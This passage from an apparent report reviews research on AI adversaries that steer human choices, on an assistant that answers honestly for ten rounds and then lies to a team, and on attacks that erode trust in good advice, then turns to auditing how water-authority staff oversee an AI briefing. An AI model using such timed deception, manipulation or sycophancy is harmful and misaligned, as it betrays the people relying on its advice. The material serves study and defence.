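An attack planned with the textbook rule would therefore have had much less influence. All four results come from simulations, but they suggest that people's learning differs from Q-learning in ways that matter to an attacker. They don't explain the difference, because the network only predicts choices. The researchers inferred the tactics from sample games, and other games may have gone differently.

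The adversary also did worse against real people (70%) than against the model of them (76.4%). One possible reason is that the people in the test differed from those in the training data. Another is that the adversary creates situations that rarely come up in ordinary play. The learner model has little data on what people do in those situations, so its predictions may be wrong. The adversary may then learn to exploit flaws in the model that people don't share. Dezfouli and colleagues tried to limit this by keeping the networks very small, with ten units for the two-square task and three for the trust game. They also suggest retraining the model on people's responses to the adversary and repeating the process. They expect this to work in many cases but haven't tested it.

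### Predicting who is susceptible

An average of 70% can include both people who were easy to steer and people who weren't. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which people would be susceptible in the two-square and go/no-go tasks. Like Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2024) in *Characterizing attractor geometry in human decision making via low-dimensional RNNs*, they fitted networks small enough for researchers to study how they work, with only four units each. They then calculated the networks' fixed points, which are the preferences at which a model would settle if the same thing kept happening, such as choosing the left square and getting nothing.

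For repeated unrewarded choices of one square, the fixed point was −0.24 in ordinary play and +1.11 under the adversary. If these numbers are the log-odds of choosing that square again, the probability rose from 44% to 75%. This would fit the tactic of rewarding a choice only occasionally, which teaches people to stay with an option after the rewards stop. But nobody in the experiment got the same result forever, so the fixed points are extrapolations from the data.

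The International Conference on Machine Learning website lists the paper by George and colleagues twice, with abstracts that differ on how much the adversary changes people's decisions. One describes an adversary that reshapes the entire pattern of decisions. According to the other, only the fixed points for unrewarded choices moved in the two-square task, with no detectable change in those for rewarded choices. The second abstract is more cautious and probably the better one to rely on.

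George and colleagues report a correlation of −0.60 between people's fixed points at baseline and their susceptibility. About 36% of people resisted the adversary, and they were nearly indifferent at baseline. The correlation may be partly a statistical artefact. Susceptibility fell by 0.86 units for each additional unit of baseline preference, which suggests that the researchers measured susceptibility as the change from baseline. If so, people whose baseline was low by chance would tend to show a large rise. The slope would be −1 if people's final preferences were unrelated to their baseline preferences, and −0.86 is close to that. Testing some people twice without an adversary would show how much of the correlation is real.

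The researchers also propose an audit in which an inspector would fit a small network to each user's record of choices and rewards, and flag users whose fixed points had moved outside the normal range. This could detect steering that no single reward would reveal. But people's habits also change for innocent reasons, such as a redesigned app or rewards becoming scarcer for everyone, so a flag would only be a reason to investigate.

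An inspector who could also see the rewards that users missed could make a simpler check. Suppose someone chose a square on 30% of turns. If the timing of its rewards was unrelated to her behaviour, she should have received about 30% of them, or seven or eight out of 25. If she received only two, someone may have been timing them. The operator would have to hand over its record of missed rewards, which a dishonest operator would be reluctant to do.

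### Lying after ten honest rounds

The greedy trustee built up trust and then exploited it, and an AI adviser can do the same. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 25 teams of three university students. Each team answered 25 rounds of trivia questions with an AI assistant. In each round, team members answered alone, saw the assistant's answer, and discussed the question. They then divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whose answer they trusted. The team scored the points it had given to those with the right answer.

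For the first ten rounds, the assistant answered honestly and was right 75% of the time. In the other fifteen, it could lie to lower the team's score. When it lied, it agreed with the player who had been most accurate so far when that player was wrong, so the lie looked like support for the team's best member.

The assistant needed to predict how much trust each lie would cost. For 12 teams, it used a cognitive model based on earlier psychological research. This model counts the assistant's right answers, n_s, and wrong answers, n_f, and gives them weights w_s and w_f. Before the model adjusts for the other team members, average trust is

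(1 + w_s n_s) / (2 + w_s n_s + w_f n_f).

If both weights are 1, trust after eight right answers and two wrong ones is 9/12, or 75%. One more wrong answer lowers it to 9/13, or 69%. The order of the answers makes no difference. For the other 13 teams, the assistant used a neural network trained on data from earlier play. The network took account of the current round and average performance over the last five rounds.

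Teams scored lower under both attacks than in their own honest rounds. The drop was statistically significant with the neural network (p < 0.01) but not with the cognitive model (p = 0.12). With only 12 teams, the second result doesn't show that the cognitive attacker was harmless. The neural network did significantly more damage than the cognitive model, which suggests that better predictions of trust make an attack more effective. However, a later version of the paper (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) reports that both attackers can harm teams and that the cognitive model predicts trust nearly as well as the neural network. The choice of model may therefore matter less than the first version implied.

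The experiment also had no teams whose assistant made more mistakes instead of planning lies, so some of the damage may have come from bad advice of any kind.

Teams gave the neural-network attacker's answers fewer points as the rounds went on, but the attacker had already made them lose points. Unlike the official, they learned the right answer after every round. If she has to wait weeks for a laboratory result, she may follow many bad briefings before she begins to doubt them.

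Replacing the people with AI wouldn't have solved the problem. Language models given the same histories and asked to divide the points did about as well as the human teams, and they also lost points under attack. The two models trained to reason step by step lost the most, partly because they had been doing better to begin with.

### Destroying trust in good advice

An attacker may want the official to ignore the briefing, for instance if it is about to give a correct warning. He then wants her to notice its mistakes. Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust and Reliance*, studied which mistakes damage trust most. Their 225 participants identified birds in pictures, saw an AI system's answer, and could then change their own.

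The researchers altered five of the first 16 pictures so that the system got them wrong. They picked the five at random for some participants, and for others chose easy pictures, on which people were likely to feel sure of their own answer. Everyone then saw ten more pictures, on which the system was always right. People who had seen it fail on easy pictures agreed with it less often on these ten than people who had seen it fail on random ones (p = 0.031). How far the wrong answer was from the right one made no detectable difference.

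The choice of pictures had a small effect, explaining only about 2% of the variation in how often people agreed with the system. The two groups were about equally likely to switch to the system's answer when their first answer differed from it, and switching is arguably the better measure of reliance. Every group saw five mistakes, so the study doesn't show how much the mistakes reduced trust overall.

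The result still makes sense, because people can judge a system only on questions they know the answer to. A contractor could make the briefing misname the river that supplies the plant. The official would spot this at once, and might then dismiss a correct warning about the filters. The mistake would be a good reason to check the warning, but not to ignore it.

Lu and colleagues also designed a program that estimates a person's current trust from her recent decisions and calculates whether another attack is worth the penalty for making it. It did better than attacking at random or attacking on every easy picture, especially when the penalty was moderate. They tested it only on simulated people, whose behaviour they had modelled partly on the experiment's participants.

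An attacker who wants to exploit users' trust in a system has to limit the errors he causes. In *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) point out that frequent errors make users stop relying on the system, and further errors then can't mislead them. In their simulations, a few well-timed attacks could do more harm than many. This work preceded their experiment on misleading explanations and had no human participants. They also searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial attacks and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors. Automatic filters did most of the sorting and may have missed some, but research on such attacks has clearly focused on machines.

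### Recognising an attack from behaviour

An observer may be able to recognise a hostile assistant from its pattern of behaviour. Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*, gave language models records of the trivia games without the questions and asked whether the assistant was hostile. With ten rounds, OpenAI's o3 was right 82% of the time and GPT-4.1 81%, but GPT-4o did no better than chance, which was 50%. With one round, every model called the assistant helpful every time unless the researchers had given that model extra training.

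The paper is inconsistent about whether the models could see the correct answers. If they could, the models may have flagged the assistant simply because it was often wrong. As with the contamination alarm, most flags would be false where attacks are rare. If one system in 100 were hostile, only about one flag in 23 would be correct, even if the 82% accuracy were real. The researchers also warn that an adversary trained to avoid detection might succeed. Such an observer could help people decide which systems to inspect first, but a flag alone wouldn't justify switching one off.

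### From laboratory games to the water plant

All these experiments used short games with low stakes. In the two-square task, participants earned 40 cents plus a cent for each smiley face. They had no evidence to weigh, and neither square was better overall. The adversary did steer their choices, but choosing the target 70% of the time wasn't a mistake, so the result doesn't show that people can be steered into bad decisions. The trust game comes closer to showing this, because investors could lose money by trusting the greedy adversary.

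An attacker would also find it hard to collect as much data on the official. If each of the 484 people who supplied the training data made 100 choices, the learner model had 48,400 choices to learn from. An official who reads 250 briefings a year, and makes one choice on each, would need about 194 years to make that many. The attack in *Learning to Lie* needed much less data, but it relied on finding out immediately who had been right. The researchers think this would make it largely ineffective in the real world.

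An attacker has better conditions in games, shopping apps and social media, where a company can watch millions of people make quick choices and control what follows each one. Unlike the adversary in the laboratory, a company also doesn't have to give every option the same number of rewards, which makes its task easier in that respect.

The same methods can help defenders. The water authority could train a learner model on many officials' past decisions and run an adversary against it. If this showed that officials were most likely to miss a bad reading late on a Friday, after a long run of clean briefings, the authority could require a second check at those times. But a contractor who obtained the result could time his report so that officials would be more likely to miss a bad reading.

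Dezfouli and colleagues published their data, and Musaffar and colleagues published the details of their attack to help people build defences. Publication seems reasonable for a trivia game, since other researchers can check the work and an attacker gains little. The case for publishing a model of how a particular water authority's staff make decisions is much weaker. The authority could use pooled records to look for risky situations, without scoring individual officials, and fix the problems before sharing the results. It should also find out what its vendor keeps, because a vendor that records every click may already have the data to build such a model.

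## Testing a working decision process

The water authority can find many of its weak points by having an auditor follow one briefing from the sensors to the official's decision and then test the steps where an error could get through. This doesn't require training an adversary against its staff.

### Following one briefing

The auditor should watch an ordinary morning instead of relying on the written procedure, because people's habits differ from the manual. For each source, she records who sees it, how long a check takes, and what happens if the source is wrong or sends nothing. The result might look like this:

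| Source | Who sees it | Time to check | If it is wrong | If it is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor log | AI system, and the official if she opens the annex | 2 hours | Other sensors may disagree | The briefing leaves the sensor out |
| Laboratory results | AI system, and the official if she rings | 10 minutes | Nobody knows until the next sample | The briefing repeats yesterday's result |
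| Contractor's maintenance log | AI system only | 50 minutes | Nobody compares it with anything | It looks like a day without repairs |
| AI briefing | Official | 3 hours, using all of the above | A contaminated plant may stay open | She rings the night engineer |

If the official has 20 minutes before she must decide, she can't follow a rule that requires her to check every important briefing. The authority would have to give the check to someone else or move the deadline. A dishonest contractor could also easily manipulate the maintenance log, because no person reads it. If one of the first three sources stops sending information, the briefing looks the same as usual, and a failure is obvious only when the briefing itself is missing.

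The auditor should also ask what the official is supposed to add. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants oversaw an AI system that graded students' tests, and most began by grading every test themselves. Some groups then suggested concentrating on cases where they expected the system to do badly, such as unusual answers or tests with zero or full marks. An official with 20 minutes needs a similar list of cases to concentrate on.

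### Estimating human error

Human reliability analysis tries to put a probability on each mistake. Engineers developed it largely for nuclear power stations, where they needed figures for operators' mistakes to set beside those for failing pumps. One method, HEART, which the ergonomist J. C. Williams devised in the 1980s, starts with a base error rate for a type of task. The analyst then picks the conditions that make errors more likely. Each has a maximum multiplier m, and the analyst judges what proportion p of its full effect applies:

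error probability = base rate × [(m₁ − 1) × p₁ + 1] × [(m₂ − 1) × p₂ + 1] × …

Suppose an analyst classes reading the briefing as a fairly simple task that people do quickly or with little attention. HEART's base error rate for such a task is 9%. Shortage of time has a multiplier of 11, and he thinks a fifth of it applies, which gives (11 − 1) × 0.2 + 1 = 3. A lack of independent checking has a multiplier of 3, and he thinks half of it applies, which gives (3 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 2. The estimated error rate is therefore 9% × 3 × 2 = 54%. A colleague who made the same adjustments but classed the work as a routine, highly practised task would start from 2% and get 12%.

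In THERP, a method Swain and Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an analyst divides a job into small steps and looks up an error rate for each. The method can also be used to estimate how many more errors get through when a second reviewer partly relies on the first. Suppose each reviewer misses 40% of errors when working alone. If they work independently, 16% of errors get past both. With what THERP calls high dependence, the second reviewer misses (1 + 0.4) / 2, or 70%, of the errors the first missed, so 28% get past both. The analyst has to judge how dependent the reviewers are.

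Critics object that the base rates rest on old data and expert judgement, and that analysts using the same method can reach very different answers, as in the HEART example. Kirwan tested the accuracy of such estimates in *The validation of three human reliability quantification techniques* (1997) by asking 30 practitioners to estimate error rates he already knew. About 72% of their estimates were within a factor of ten of the true rate. That may be enough to separate a very risky step from a very safe one, but if the true rate is 5%, estimates of 0.5% and 50% would both fall within that range. The authority can use HEART to see which conditions matter most, such as shortage of time, but it shouldn't present the 54% as a measurement.

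### Looking for unsafe actions

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) does not use probabilities. Its inventor, the engineer Nancy Leveson, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. For example, residents could drink unsafe water even if the sensor, the summary and the official all met their specifications.

The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. They then draw who controls what and what feedback each controller gets, and ask how each action could be unsafe. For closing the plant, the four standard questions might produce these answers:

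| How the action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | The plant stays open while the water is contaminated |
| Someone takes it in the wrong situation | The plant closes while firefighters need the water |
| It comes too early or too late | The plant closes after most residents have had breakfast |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The plant reopens before a second clean sample |

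Finally, the analysts look for why each of these could happen. The official might keep the plant open because she believes the laboratory has tested the water today, when the briefing has repeated yesterday's result. HEART would treat this as a reading error. STPA leads the analysts to the missing feedback, which the authority can supply by putting the sample date beside the result. But STPA can't show how often the problem occurs, and it covers only the hazards that somebody on the team thinks of.

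### When AI drafts the hazard analysis

A team short of ideas may ask an AI system to draft its list of hazards. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that this can narrow what the team considers. The draft defines what counts as a hazard, and engineers spend their time checking its entries instead of looking for others. If they find a hazard that isn't in the draft, they may doubt themselves and drop it. Managers who see a draft produced in minutes may also cut the time for review.

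Siddique models each effect as a fraction of the engineer's ability to find what the draft missed. He assumes that the draft's framing leaves 80% of the possible hazards in view, that 30% of the engineer's effort goes into looking for new ones, that she keeps 70% of those she finds, and that she has 60% of the usual time. Multiplying these gives 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 10%. An engineer who would find 85% of hazards alone would then find only 8.6% of those missing from the draft. If the draft contains 65% of all hazards, the two together find

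65% + 35% × 8.6% = 68%,

which is worse than the engineer alone.

This result is theoretical. Siddique says the fractions are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The model also assumes that someone who spends 30% of her effort looking for new hazards finds 30% as many as she would with her full effort, although the first half-hour of a search may turn up most of the obvious ones. According to the paper, reviewing a draft is no worse than working alone if the AI system finds at least 74% of hazards, but the paper's formula gives about 84%.

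In the model, people and the AI system find 88% of hazards when they work separately and then combine their lists, compared with 68% when one engineer reviews a draft. But the 88% is for three engineers. With one engineer, the formula gives 84%, which is still far better than reviewing a draft but no better than the engineer working alone.

Siddique cites a 2024 study of STPA in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe actions that ChatGPT-4 listed. That model is now old, and the study doesn't show whether reading such a list stops people from thinking of other hazards. The authority could test this by having some teams write their own list before seeing the AI system's, while others start from the AI system's draft. Writing a list first takes only a few hours, so it is a sensible precaution even while the theory is untested.

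### The reliance table

A hazard analysis identifies where the official might rely on the briefing too much, but it can't show whether she does. To test this, the authority can give her 100 past cases in which it now knows the right answer. For each case, she decides from the raw records, sees the AI system's answer, and decides again. Suppose the first decisions come out like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
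|---|---|---|
| Official right | 50 | 10 |
| Official wrong | 30 | 10 |

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) measures what people do when either they or the AI system is right, but not both. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person adopts the system's answer, out of those where only the system was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which she keeps her own answer, out of those where only she was right. Suppose she is right in 60 cases and the system in 80, including 50 where both are right. The system alone is then right in 30 cases, and she alone in 10. If she adopts the system's answer in 24 of the 30 and keeps her own in 4 of the 10, her relative AI reliance is 80% and her relative self-reliance is 40%.

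If she doesn't change her mind where the two agreed, her final accuracy is

50 + 24 + 4 = 78%.

She scored 60% alone, so the system has helped her, but she would have scored 80% by always accepting its answer. She abandoned six correct judgements of her own and rejected six correct answers from the system. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the final result beats both the person alone and the AI system alone, so hers fails their test. That test is too crude for a water plant, where one missed contamination may do more harm than several needless closures. The authority should therefore fill in the table separately for clean and contaminated water.

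How often she changed her answer is a much less informative measure. She switched in 30 of the 40 cases where the two disagreed. Depending on which 30 they were, her final accuracy could have been anywhere from 70% to 90%. Switching in 30 at random would have given her 75% on average, so her ability to tell good advice from bad added only three percentage points. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, makes the same criticism of agreement and switching rates. Each rate appeared in eight of the experiments.

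A single overall score can also mislead by hiding how people handle bad advice. In two experiments, explanations of an AI system's answers made people more likely to accept good advice but not measurably better at rejecting bad advice. In the first, by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 crowd workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. When the system highlighted the words behind its answer, relative AI reliance (how often people switched from a wrong answer to correct advice) rose from 30% to 39%. Relative self-reliance (how often they kept a correct answer despite wrong advice) was 69%, compared with 72% without the highlighting, a difference that could be chance. In the second, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall share of appropriate responses by 2 to 4 percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice in 38% of cases with explanations and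 40% without.

The official has to record her own answer first, or nobody can tell whether the system persuaded her or she already agreed. This makes the test slow, because 100 cases at three hours each take seven and a half working weeks. She reads the briefing first on an ordinary morning, so she may also be more independent in the test than usual.

### Do both fail on the same cases?

The official can't correct the AI system on cases that she also gets wrong. If her errors and the system's were independent, both would be wrong in 8% of cases (40% × 20%). In the example, both are wrong in 10% of cases, 1.25 times as many.

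Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals calculate this ratio before they adopt an AI system, and reject the system if the ratio is above a limit such as 1.2. In their invented example, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of 1,000 cases, the model in 7.5%, and both in 1.5%, about twice the rate expected if their errors were independent. The test needs a large number of cases. By their calculation, a clinician and model with fully independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000. A water authority could not collect that many cases, and Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published a table of these errors for its own cases.

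In 58 sampled cases from one trial, an AI model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered after the clinician, and 3% of the time when it answered first. The authority should therefore hide the official's answer from any AI system meant to check it.

### Planting errors

Only ten of the official's 100 cases tested whether she would keep a correct answer after receiving wrong advice. She did so in four, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. If the real briefing is wrong once in 200 mornings, the authority would need 2,000 mornings to collect ten errors, so planting errors is quicker.

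For decades, airports have tested baggage screeners while they work. Software adds images of guns, knives and bombs to X-rays of passengers' bags, and immediately tells the screener whether she has found a planted one. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. Screeners who found more planted images were also better at catching real prohibited items that people tried to smuggle past them. An earlier study found this link in one dataset but not in another.

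About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if the score has consequences for someone's job. By the standard formula they use, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 images per screener, and reaching 0.9 would take about 390.

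If the authority plants errors in 2% of the official's 250 briefings a year, she sees five a year and would need 20 years to see 100. If she catches three of five, her true detection rate could be between about 15% and 95%, so the result is useless for judging her. If ten officials catch 30 of 50 between them, the range is roughly 45% to 74%, which is still wide but can show that the process has a problem.

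The choice of errors matters as much as the number. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted eight defects in an AI system's work. Five were visible in the text, but participants could find the other three only by checking a claim against its evidence. A test with only visible defects would fail to identify an official who reads the text carefully but never checks the evidence in the annex.

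The authority should also plant omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI review systems. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that no system caught were all deletions of information. The study didn't count false alarms and tested only AI systems, but people also have difficulty noticing missing information.

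*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) recommends changing one thing in a case whose right answer is known, and comparing the results of an ordinary request with those of an explicit instruction to look for errors. The comparison would help show why the official misses an error. If she finds it only when told to look, she probably wasn't checking, but if she misses it even then, she may lack the knowledge or records she needs.

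Testing staff with planted errors also changes how they perform, because errors then seem less rare, which weakens the prevalence effect. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls, and planted Ts helped them find the real ones. When students had to look for both T and O, the benefit depended on how often each letter was planted. If an authority plants only false sensor readings, its staff may therefore get better at spotting those, and score higher on its tests, without getting better at noticing a missing laboratory result.

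Staff may also recognise planted errors by their style. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated a sample of planted images and saw visual flaws in 24% of them.

### Removing the system and reading the logs

None of these tests shows whether the official could manage if the briefing didn't arrive. To find out, the authority has to withhold it. Twice a year, it could give her the raw records from ten past cases and compare her results with any kept from before the briefings began. The comparison can reveal a loss of skill, though not its cause. It can't detect over-reliance, because she has no advice to rely on. The authority could also cut one laboratory feed in a rehearsal and time how long staff take to notice the missing data.

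Logs are easier to collect, because the software can record whether she opened the annex, how long she spent and how often she overrode the recommendation. If she opened it on 12 of 250 mornings, the authority has good evidence that she seldom checks. The logs don't show whether her decisions were right, and time is an ambiguous measure because people can get faster without getting more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change.

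Incident reports can reveal combinations of events that nobody thought to test, such as a software update on the same night as a change of staff. But people report only what they notice, and they report less if they expect punishment. To encourage reporting in US aviation, NASA collects the reports instead of the regulator, and the regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports can't show how common a problem is. A rise may mean that more is going wrong or that staff have become more willing to report it.

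### Exercises against staff

A red team attacks its own organisation to find weaknesses. It could ring the official and pretend to be the laboratory, or falsify the maintenance log of a past case. It could also give her a chatbot with a hidden goal, as in the Google DeepMind evaluation. The exercise tests whether her procedure stops the attack, for example because she always rings the laboratory back on a number she already has. Staff should agree to the exercise in advance, and the team should use past cases so that no trick can affect the real water supply.

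Two smaller tests cover influences that a red team may overlook. The authority can randomly vary which option is pre-ticked on a practice form and check whether people's decisions change with it. It can also ask the AI system about the same records twice, suggesting once that the sensor is faulty and once that the water is bad. If the system agrees both times, it is fitting its answer to the user's suggestion.

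| Test | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Process map and STPA | Missing checks, shared sources, unnoticed silence | How often people skip the checks they have |
| Reliance table | Over-reliance, rejection of good advice | Fatigue, deliberate manipulation |
| Planted errors | Complacency, automation bias, falling vigilance | Rejection of good advice, errors unlike the planted ones |
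| Work without the system | Deskilling, never-skilling | Over-reliance |
| Logs | Skipped checks, hurried approval | Whether the decision was right |
| Red-team exercise | Manipulation, forged sources | Slow changes in habit |
| Swapped form | Defaults and other steering by design | Faults in the evidence |
| Opposite leading questions | Sycophancy | How much it influences the user |
| Incident reports | Unforeseen combinations | Harm that nobody noticed |

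An authority that can do only two of these might start with the map and a few planted omissions. The map takes a few days to make, and the omissions test the failure that staff are least likely to notice by themselves.

### From test subjects to senior officials

People may behave better when they know they are being tested. The airport's screeners knew that the software was monitoring them, and their scores still predicted how well they detected real smuggled items, so awareness doesn't make a test worthless. Awareness probably matters more in a one-day exercise, because an official can easily stay alert for a day.

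Published experiments are a weak substitute for an authority's own tests. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had lay people or crowd workers as participants, and seven used a simulated AI system. Some research, such as Fan and colleagues' work on the timing of attacks, also simulates the people, so its results depend on how well the simulation reproduces changes in people's trust.

Results from crowd workers could overstate or understate how easily a senior official is fooled. She knows far more than they do and has more to lose, which should make her harder to fool. But she also has less time per decision, reads summaries of other people's summaries, and may have nobody who dares to question her. Hardly any senior official makes 100 comparable decisions with known outcomes, so the reliance table can't test her on her most important work. The authority can instead test the staff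 who prepare her papers and rehearse past crisis decisions with her. A rehearsal can show that she never asked where a figure came from, but it can't measure her error rate.

Results may not carry over between countries, as India's figures in the DeepMind evaluation showed. They also may not carry over between professions, or even between neighbouring organisations. Kahn and colleagues compare two American air defence systems. They describe the Army's approach to Patriot as biased towards the system and the Navy's approach to AEGIS as biased towards the human, so an audit of one service would have been a poor guide to the other.

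Testing also produces sensitive records, which could help an attacker or let a manager dismiss the official based on five planted errors. The law may limit how an employer collects such records. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an employee whose company had read his private messages, partly because the Romanian courts hadn't established whether the company had warned him beforehand. The authority can tell staff that it keeps logs and plants errors without saying when it will plant them. It would lose little by deleting names from the pooled results, since it has too few results to judge anyone individually.
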